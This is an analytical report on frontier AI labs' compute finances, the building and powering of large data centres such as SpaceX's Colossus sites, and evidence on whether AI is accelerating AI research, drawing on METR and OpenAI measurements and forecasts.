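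Investors disagree about what Anthropic is worth. The company sold its shares at $83 in November, and they opened at $111.50. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives analysts' early estimates, which range from a fair value of $92 at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research. By 25 November the shares had fallen to $82.79. A share price reflects what buyers expect the company to earn, so even a high price doesn't prove that customers will pay for the chips.

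### What financial pressure could do to safety decisions

Some of the pressure is written into Anthropic's documents. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. The company also told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments.

Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. These protections don't bind Google or Broadcom, whose rights come from contracts.

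Both chief executives have said that safety comes first. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, citing concerns about AI safety, though some experts suspect he also feared a poor valuation. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as less firm, because in it Anthropic indicates that it will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does. The promise and the prospectus are consistent if Amodei means that Anthropic will hold back a particular model until it passes its tests.

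We can only infer how a compute bill would affect such a decision. Suppose that safety tests gave Anthropic reason to delay a new model by three months. It would owe about $18 billion for compute over those months whether or not it released the model. Its existing models would still bring in revenue, so the delay would mainly slow its growth, but it needs that growth to meet its payment schedule. Managers in that position have a reason to read an ambiguous test result favourably, even if nobody tells them to.

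Anthropic could still delay training more capable models, because its contracts oblige it only to pay for the chips. During a delay, it could use them to serve customers or for safety research. A director could ask in advance for a plan for such a delay, including how many months the company could go without a new model before it ran short of cash.

Anthropic's answer today would probably be reassuring, given its $237 billion. OpenAI's might be less reassuring, because it expects to run out of its March funding by 2028. It aims to have an automated AI researcher that same year, so it could be asking investors for money while it decides whether that system is safe to use.

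## Checking whether the data centres will be built and powered

After a lab signs a contract for a data centre, someone still has to build it, connect it to power and fill it with working chips. Outsiders can follow much of this work because a gigawatt site is visible from space and usually needs local permits. SpaceX is the most demanding test because it has set an extremely fast growth target and reports its capacity every quarter.

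### How outsiders track a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a site's computing power from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch identifies the type of cooling unit in satellite images, counts the units and their fans, and uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the units can remove. It then subtracts an allowance for lights and power supplies.

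Epoch estimated that a Google building in Omaha had 210.5 megawatts of cooling, based on its seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. A permit listed a water flow that works out to about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch expects 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so a site it puts at 1 gigawatt probably has between 0.7 and 1.4. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

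Other evidence can catch such mistakes, but each kind has gaps.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Land clearing, roofs, cooling units, substations | Who uses the site, which chips are inside, and cooling with no visible fans |
| Permits | Planned buildings; number and size of generators | Later changes of plan; backup generators that cover only part of the load |
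| Turbine counts | Generating equipment on the ground | Whether the turbines are running, and whether they legally may |
| Grid filings | How much power a developer has requested | Requests that lead to nothing; power generated on site |
| Company reports | Number and type of chips, some customers | Whether installed chips are working |

Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, so the database is better for checking a named site than a company's total. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks sites by satellite but sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Most readers therefore can't check its site lists.

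A project can look late if its planned and current power are measured differently. In mid-November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, which republishes Epoch's figures, listed OpenAI's Abilene site at 824 megawatts, against a plan of 1,154 by 1 November. The planned figure is 1.4 times the current one, which is Epoch's usual ratio of a whole site's power to that of its computing equipment. The list is therefore probably comparing two different measures, in which case the 330-megawatt gap does not show a delay.

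### Buildings, power and working chips

A finished data centre building has a roof and cooling equipment, and an energised site also has electricity, from the grid or its own generators. Neither can compute anything until a company installs, connects and starts running chips there. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said his problem was having chips in storage that he could not plug in, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. SpaceX may instead have buildings without chips at its newest sites, where photographs show the buildings but not whether chips are inside.

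In January 2026 Musk indicated that Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest site, had reached a gigawatt. 3DTested reported that Epoch AI had found only about 350 megawatts of cooling there, far too little for the 550,000 chips the site was supposed to be running. Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May. According to Epoch's *Colossus 2*, it had 239 megawatts of computing equipment in January, 490 in April and 946 in mid-June. Musk's claim was about five months early, and Epoch's forecast was about a month off.

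SpaceX's figures were more believable by the summer. It reported 1.4 gigawatts across its sites at the end of June. Epoch's figure of 946 megawatts for Colossus 2, plus about 300 at Colossus 1, gives a total of about 1.25 gigawatts. Epoch relied partly on SpaceX's filings, so this check is not fully independent, but its separate calculations from cooling and turbines put Colossus 2 at roughly 850 and 900 megawatts respectively.

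Since SpaceX's "nameplate" figure includes idle chips, payments from customers are better evidence that chips work. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX the full monthly fee only after SpaceX has delivered all the contracted capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Its next financial reports should help show whether delivery was on time.

### Whether SpaceX can reach 13 gigawatts

Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of data centre capacity on 30 September 2026, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Musk said in October that he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Capacity grew by about 0.09 gigawatts a month over the year to September, and would have to grow by about 0.75 a month from then on to reach 13 by the end of 2027.

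| Period | Capacity | Gigawatts added per month |
|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2026, achieved | 0.6 to 1.7 | 0.09 |
| July to September 2026, achieved | 1.4 to 1.7 | 0.10 |
| October to December 2026, target | 1.7 to 2.5–3 | 0.27–0.43 |
| October 2026 to December 2027, target | 1.7 to 13 | 0.75 |

SpaceX would have to build about eight times as fast as it did over the past year. A growing company should add more each year, so percentage growth is a fairer comparison. SpaceX's capacity grew by about 9% a month that year and would need to grow by about 14.5% a month. At the old rate it would reach a little over 6 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

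The targets for 2026 are much easier to believe. Heffernan reports that in September Musk said 220,000 more GB300 chips would be running within a week or so, another 220,000 in November and, with luck, a third batch by late December. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX's prospectus puts a batch that size at more than 400 megawatts. Two batches would bring SpaceX to about 2.5 gigawatts and three to about 2.9. SpaceX had also aimed for nearly 2.2 gigawatts by the end of October, but by 24 November it had not confirmed reaching that target.

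SemiAnalysis thinks the 2027 target is achievable. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, published in August, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) expected SpaceX to build about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. They cited its conversion of an old factory into the 300-megawatt Colossus 1 in 122 days, its use of on-site gas power, and rents high enough to repay a cluster's cost in under a year. They also expected Nvidia to help with financing.

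By November, SemiAnalysis had identified more than 9 gigawatts of SpaceX sites, including 3.6 gigawatts under construction, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google's 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. One building at Colossus 2 took about five months, and SpaceX is aiming for four months at another in Southaven, Mississippi. Most rivals need eight to twelve months. SemiAnalysis expects Tesla to supply prefabricated electrical and cooling systems.

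The construction figures support the target more strongly than they first appear to. At five months per building, adding 0.75 gigawatts a month requires about 3.8 gigawatts under construction at any time, and SpaceX already has nearly that much. The 9 gigawatts includes existing sites, so about 4 gigawatts of the target has no identified site. But if SpaceX can build in five months, it could start the last buildings as late as July 2027.

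Supplying all these buildings with power, chips and money at once is the harder part. Computing equipment for another 10 gigawatts in 2027 would cost about $95 billion a quarter, at Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* reports that SpaceX spent $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth. It calls the physical task "a massive ask". The investment firm ARK forecast less than 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. The evidence supports 6 to 8 gigawatts better than 13, though even 6 would be more than three times what SpaceX had in September.

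### The turbines that power Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its gas turbines are across the state line in Southaven. According to Cleanview, the site had no utility power in mid-May 2026. The number of turbines rose from 27 in February to 69 in July. Gizmodo reported that emails between a state official and a consultant helped reveal part of the increase. Public records like these can help track changes between satellite images.

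Tom's Hardware, relying on SemiAnalysis, later counted 89 turbines able to supply about 2.5 gigawatts. Regulators will eventually let SpaceX run only about 1.24 gigawatts of its own turbines. An estimate that includes all the installed turbines would therefore overstate the site's long-term gas power by a factor of two.

Under an agreement with Mississippi's environmental regulator, SpaceX must remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, as Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* reports. A permitted plant with 41 turbines will replace them. SemiAnalysis expects another 1.2 gigawatts from the grid, which would still leave the site about 300 megawatts short. Batteries can cover brief peaks, but they must recharge, so a lasting shortfall would require more outside power or less computing. SpaceX also has to replace the temporary turbines in the same year that it plans to add 10 gigawatts.

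Residents and civil rights groups object to the pollution and to how SpaceX obtained its power. The company argued that turbines running for less than a year needed no permit, according to *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power* (Wittenberg, 2026). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled otherwise, and that a drone's thermal camera recorded unpermitted turbines running nearly two weeks later. In April, Earthjustice and another group sued on behalf of the civil rights organisation NAACP.

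Representative Frank Pallone wrote to Musk that the turbines could emit about 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and more than 40 tons of formaldehyde. Other residents have sued over "inescapable and pervasive" noise. SpaceX replied that local air quality still meets or exceeds EPA standards and that it is investing in emission controls. The claims about air pollution could both be true, because a large new source does not always push a whole area over the limit. The NAACP's case is mainly about whether the turbines needed permits, which can't be determined from air readings.

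The disputes have not stopped the site. A federal court refused to dismiss the NAACP's case (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). A week later, the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*).

The possible fines are also small next to the rent, so a court order to switch off the turbines would matter far more. The NAACP seeks up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026), or about $45 million for a year. Even if a court fined SpaceX separately for each of the 27 turbines in the original suit, a year's fines would total about $1.2 billion, less than two weeks of Anthropic's rent at the full rate.

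### Delays, and what causes them

Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt projects lag. About 40 such sites would add up to a gigawatt. NDTV Profit's *AI Compute Race*, citing CNBC, adds that Anthropic has held talks in Britain and the Nordic countries.

OpenAI replied that "different workloads need different infrastructure". This is reasonable, because small clusters can serve customers well even though training a large model requires many chips working together. The search for small sites is therefore weak evidence that any particular project is late, but it suggests that both labs want more capacity than their large sites can supply soon.

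Individual projects provide more direct evidence of delay. SemiAnalysis reports that late pipelines have affected Project Jupiter, a 1.3-gigawatt Oracle site. Permitting delays also made Oracle switch that project to less polluting fuel cells, and the cloud company Nebius made the same switch in New Jersey. Some developers are now reselling turbines they ordered for failed projects.

Grid connections take the longest. In 2024, developers could often get power within two or three years, but by 2026 the wait in many of the main AI markets was four to seven years, according to Ambition Capital's investor newsletter *The Race for the Warm Shell*. A data centre that takes five months to build can therefore spend years without a grid connection.

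Gas turbines avoid that wait but are also in short supply. Musk blames the difficulty of casting blades and vanes, and says that making them at SpaceX could bring turbines into service up to 18 months sooner. Chips could also run short. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* based its estimate on the company's August plan, which was smaller than its present one. A regulator or investor checking a 2027 target should ask for delivery dates for all three, because a late turbine can delay a data centre even if the chips arrive early.

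### The turn to gas, and its emissions

Developers plan 177 gigawatts of gas power dedicated to data centres, according to *How AI is powered* (2026) by Better Data Center Project, a group critical of the build-out. Many of these projects may never go ahead. For example, SpaceX's proposed $24 billion gas plant and computing site in Texas has no approval yet and faces a public hearing on 9 December, according to Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI*.

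Anthropic reportedly took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for about $3.4 billion, according to Cybernews. That is about $2 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment and its buildings costs $38 billion. Even expensive generators can therefore save a lab money if they keep its chips from sitting idle.

Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic's power use will cause 17 million to 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2028. Its central estimate of 32 million tonnes is slightly more than the 31.1 million tonnes California's power plants emitted in 2024. The estimate covers between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts that the group could link to particular sites, and assumes that 87% of the electricity will come from gas and 11% from coal. With that mix, one gigawatt used all year would emit about 4.2 million tonnes.

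The group assumes that gas and coal plants will meet all of Anthropic's added demand, because wind and solar farms can't produce more on request. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which is sound for estimating the short-term effect of new demand. But the group compares the result with average emissions for the whole US grid and with figures that Google, Microsoft and Meta calculated from grid averages, which makes Anthropic look worse than a like-for-like comparison would. Anthropic says it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar power. The group found disclosed renewable commitments only in Norway and Canada.

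About a quarter of the contracted power would come from on-site gas plants. Simple turbines and engines, which waste more fuel than modern gas plants, would supply 80% of that. Emissions could fall quickly if Anthropic later connects these sites to a cleaner grid, but could continue for decades if it keeps the generators as its main supply.

### Local consent and electricity bills

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

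These measures are mostly local, so a developer who loses in one town can try another. But moving takes time, and the labs' schedules leave little room for delay. Uko reports that local opposition blocked 45 American projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

National polls suggest other towns may be just as hostile. AIAIAI.FYI cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. It also cites a Pew survey from July and August in which 54% said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Only the Pew figures show a change over time, and they measure views on environmental harm, not on construction. Neither result shows how many people would accept a nearby site in return for lower bills or more tax revenue.

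Data centres can raise other customers' bills. A utility may build a substation or power line for a new site and spread the cost across all its customers, who keep paying if the data centre closes or uses less power than expected. Ohio's utility regulator responded in 2025 by requiring new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less.

Data centres can also raise households' electricity bills by contributing to shortages. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. Its auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs for reliability, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Shortages like this raise the price of electricity for everyone, including households whose utility spent nothing on connecting a data centre.

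Federal and state regulators share responsibility for these costs. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to set rules for connecting users above 20 megawatts to the transmission grid, and proposed that these users pay for all the upgrades they need. The commission issued orders on large users in June 2026. It regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, but states set the rates that households pay, so a federal order can't by itself keep these costs off household bills.

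OpenAI promised in January 2026 to pay its own way on energy so that its sites would not raise local prices. In February, Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover any consumer price increases they cause. The cost of an upgrade is fairly easy to check against a utility's accounts, but it is much harder to work out how much of a price increase one company caused when many data centres are competing for the same power. A state regulator could make Anthropic's promise more useful by choosing who calculates the company's share and writing the payment into the utility's contract before construction starts.

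## Testing the forecast that AI will automate AI research

The labs' spending makes most sense if AI will soon do much of the work of improving AI. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern" and is still aiming for a full automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic and outside evaluators have also published measurements. Most of these measurements cover how much the labs use AI or how well it does on tests, and only a few directly address whether research is going faster.

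### What OpenAI's research intern can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set this goal, defined it and measured its own success. The definition includes no minimum success rate, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as missing the goal.

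OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. The definition allows for this because an intern works under direction. These results are weaker support for the claim about tasks lasting a few days, so a regulator could ask for the success rate on tasks of two or three days.

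In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly between kinds of work. Two of the rates below come from a Russian technology site's report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

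| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

OpenAI's agents are much better at watching and explaining research than at building the systems it depends on, so their average success rate depends on which tasks researchers give them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in this selection may explain part of the improvement. Researchers may have learned which tasks suit the agents, which would raise the success rate, or come to trust them with harder work, which would lower it.

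### Usage is easier to measure than progress

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, regardless of what it produces. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) mistakenly described this as more than three days of "research output", but an agent that spends eight hours on a bug it never fixes still adds a full workday to the total.

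According to Infobae, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day by October, 11 times as many as in May. This is about 40 a week, or 8 per day over a five-day working week, so usage grew by more than comparing 3.1 with 5.7 suggests. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day.

Usage has risen elevenfold, but the measured pace of progress in capabilities has so far risen only slightly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, progress since August 2025 has run at 16.4 points a year, about 17% faster. That rate is an average over more than a year, so a recent jump might not show up in it, and research done with this autumn's agents may take months to reach a finished model.

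OpenAI acknowledges the problem. Its experiments per researcher reached a record in August, despite a recent pause in some training after a security incident, but OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had also grown. It expects research as a whole to speed up by less than the growth in these activity measures.

Anthropic's best-known figure also measures usage. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the company said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged, meaning code that engineers accepted into its shared software. This doesn't mean that Claude did 80% of the research, because engineers also decide what to write, check it and interpret the results of experiments. In a personal post, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, examined what Anthropic's growth in code output implies, and a reader of the post spelled out the simplest case. If coding took half of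 engineers' time and the rest of their work couldn't be sped up, even instant coding could only double their output of code. A larger increase would mean either that other work had sped up too or that some of the extra code was of little use.

Asking staff how much faster they work is no better. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Developers had also misjudged their speed in METR's 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. In that trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed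 on a random selection of them. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Today's agents are much better than the tools in that trial, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

### Whether Anthropic's research has sped up

The most direct study of research progress so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

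METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This estimate is based on a measurement reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

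METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but others remain. METR says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Ramez Naam, a sceptic of the fastest forecasts, adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

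Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Those are reasonable grounds for withholding methods, but weaker grounds for withholding totals such as the growth in spending on experiments, which would help test Imas and Garicano's explanation.

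OpenAI's account of its own progress differs from METR's account of Anthropic. In November Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower scores are better. The scores improved much faster in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

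Log-perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI had made that progress in later stages of training. A lab's progress could therefore speed up greatly without this showing in its log-perplexity.

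### How METR measures task length

METR also tests models itself. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran each model on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks got longer and found the length at which the curve crossed 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

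In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that such figures are almost no guide to real work. He notes that a computer scores every task, that no task involves working with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Long tasks are expensive to time, so by January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. These problems make the number of hours less certain than the improvement, because a model that completes tasks every earlier model failed has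 improved even if nobody knows exactly how long those tasks would take a person.

METR's November tests also included tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is part of an AI researcher's job, so the result on evaluation design is more relevant to OpenAI's 2028 target than the 27-hour figure is.

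### Extending the trend to March 2028

November 2026 to March 2028 is 16 months, or 4.4 doublings at one every 3.6 months. That many doublings would turn 27 hours into about 590, nearly 15 weeks of full-time work. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the result would be about 130 hours.

If the recent trend holds, the best public model in March 2028 would have a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's that are more than three months long. Such a model would be extremely useful for research, even though it would fail half the time. But the calculation doesn't show whether it could choose a worthwhile project or recognise when a project was no longer worthwhile.

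OpenAI's data on real research tasks support a much lower forecast. A curve like METR's, fitted to OpenAI's success rates, gives a 50% success rate on tasks that take a little under an hour in March 2026 and a little over two hours in October. This estimate is rough because each month has only two data points and the mix of tasks changes. The estimate implies that the task length doubles about every five months, which would bring it to roughly 24 hours, or three working days, by March 2028.

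| Starting point | Doubling time | 50% success in March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 27 hours | 3.6 months | About 590 hours |
| METR's tests, 27 hours | 7 months | About 130 hours |
| OpenAI's research tasks, just over 2 hours | About 5 months | About 24 hours |

METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents managed in October, but the two may estimate task length differently. Naam explains that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's figures reflect the time its own specialists would need, that difference alone could account for most of the gap.

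Naam argues that the gap is wider when agents have to be reliable. He calculates that agents can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success, while extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the task length at 80% success grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than those extrapolations predicted. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks rose quickly over a similar period, so its agents seem to have improved at hard tasks faster than they became reliable at easy ones. Reliability matters less when an agent's work is quick to check, because a lab can run several agents and keep the best result.

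### How much faster a partly automated lab could go

The work that humans still have to do limits how much even very capable agents can speed up a lab. Amdahl's law, originally devised to estimate the benefit of adding processors to a computer, can be used to calculate this limit.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work. If AI does its share instantly, people still need 20 days for theirs, so the project goes five times as fast. If AI works ten times as fast as people, its share takes 8 days, the project takes 28, and the speed-up is about 3.6. In general, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the automated share of the work and s is how many times faster AI does it. The speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s becomes.

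The formula uses the share of work that is automated, so Anthropic's figure for code can't be put into it directly. If coding took half of researchers' time and Claude did 80% of it instantly, Claude would remove 40% of the work. Anthropic's research would then go at most about 1.7 times as fast, and less after counting the time engineers spend checking the code.

The same formula can be applied in reverse to METR's estimate for Anthropic. If research is twice as fast and AI explains 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast. To do that, AI would have to remove at least 44% of the original work. That seems high for assistants that mostly help people rather than replace them, but it is possible if they help with nearly every task.

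The limit on the speedup is much less reassuring as automation approaches 100%. It is fivefold when AI does 80% of the work, tenfold at 90%, and a hundredfold at 99%. A lab could therefore see modest gains for years and then a sudden jump as AI takes over the last few kinds of work. A forecaster who expects people to keep 20% of the work indefinitely needs to explain which 20%, and why AI won't learn it.

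The law also assumes that the lab keeps doing the same work in the same proportions. A lab with cheap agents can change its methods, for instance by testing 50 rough ideas instead of arguing over the best 5. That could speed up research more than the formula allows, or waste a lot of computing on bad ideas.

### What might hold acceleration back

Compute is the most concrete constraint, because experiments need chips. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink. It asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Staff valued the agents highly, but were less willing to give up compute than headcount.

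METR replies that it saw no evidence that compute, data or algorithms would seriously limit Anthropic over the next 12 months. It is not confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it learned more. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, has said that a very large part of the acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently. If agents can find ways to get the same result from fewer chips, a shortage of chips is less likely to stop them.

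Judgement has so far been harder to automate. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring did the same for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, though, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. These accounts are the first sign in OpenAI's own reports of AI helping to come up with research ideas, the part of the job that was supposed to remain human. However, they are a few people's recollections, and ideas that come out of a conversation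 are hard to attribute. Another researcher said they had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

The third constraint is that some work is hard to check. Labs improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This works best when a computer can score the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody can score a choice of research direction until months or years after it is made.

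Optimists reply that much of AI research is checkable, since a researcher can measure whether a change makes a model train faster or predict better. METR tested this in July 2026 on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contestants needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each had a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

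The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. So a checkable goal was not enough for those models to beat people cheaply. The models started from a record that contestants had already improved 78 times, which left few easy gains. Labs have since released much stronger models.

Pachocki thinks mathematics shows how quickly this could change. OpenAI gave its models open problems for over a year, and after one upgrade they began solving long-standing questions one after another. He suggests that a similar "avalanche" of basic advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, because deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. The analogy is good for ideas that a small experiment can confirm, but weaker for ideas that work only at the largest scale, because checking a proof takes far fewer resources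 than a full training run.

### Forecasts, and what would tell them apart

Forecasters who look at this evidence differ by more than a decade:

- Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's internal data in November 2026. On that trend Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.
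- Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year Patel had put superintelligence most of a decade away or more.
- Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave about a 20% chance, in a debate that Patel published on 27 November, of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.
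- Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan gave no date in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026). They expect rapid progress and take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

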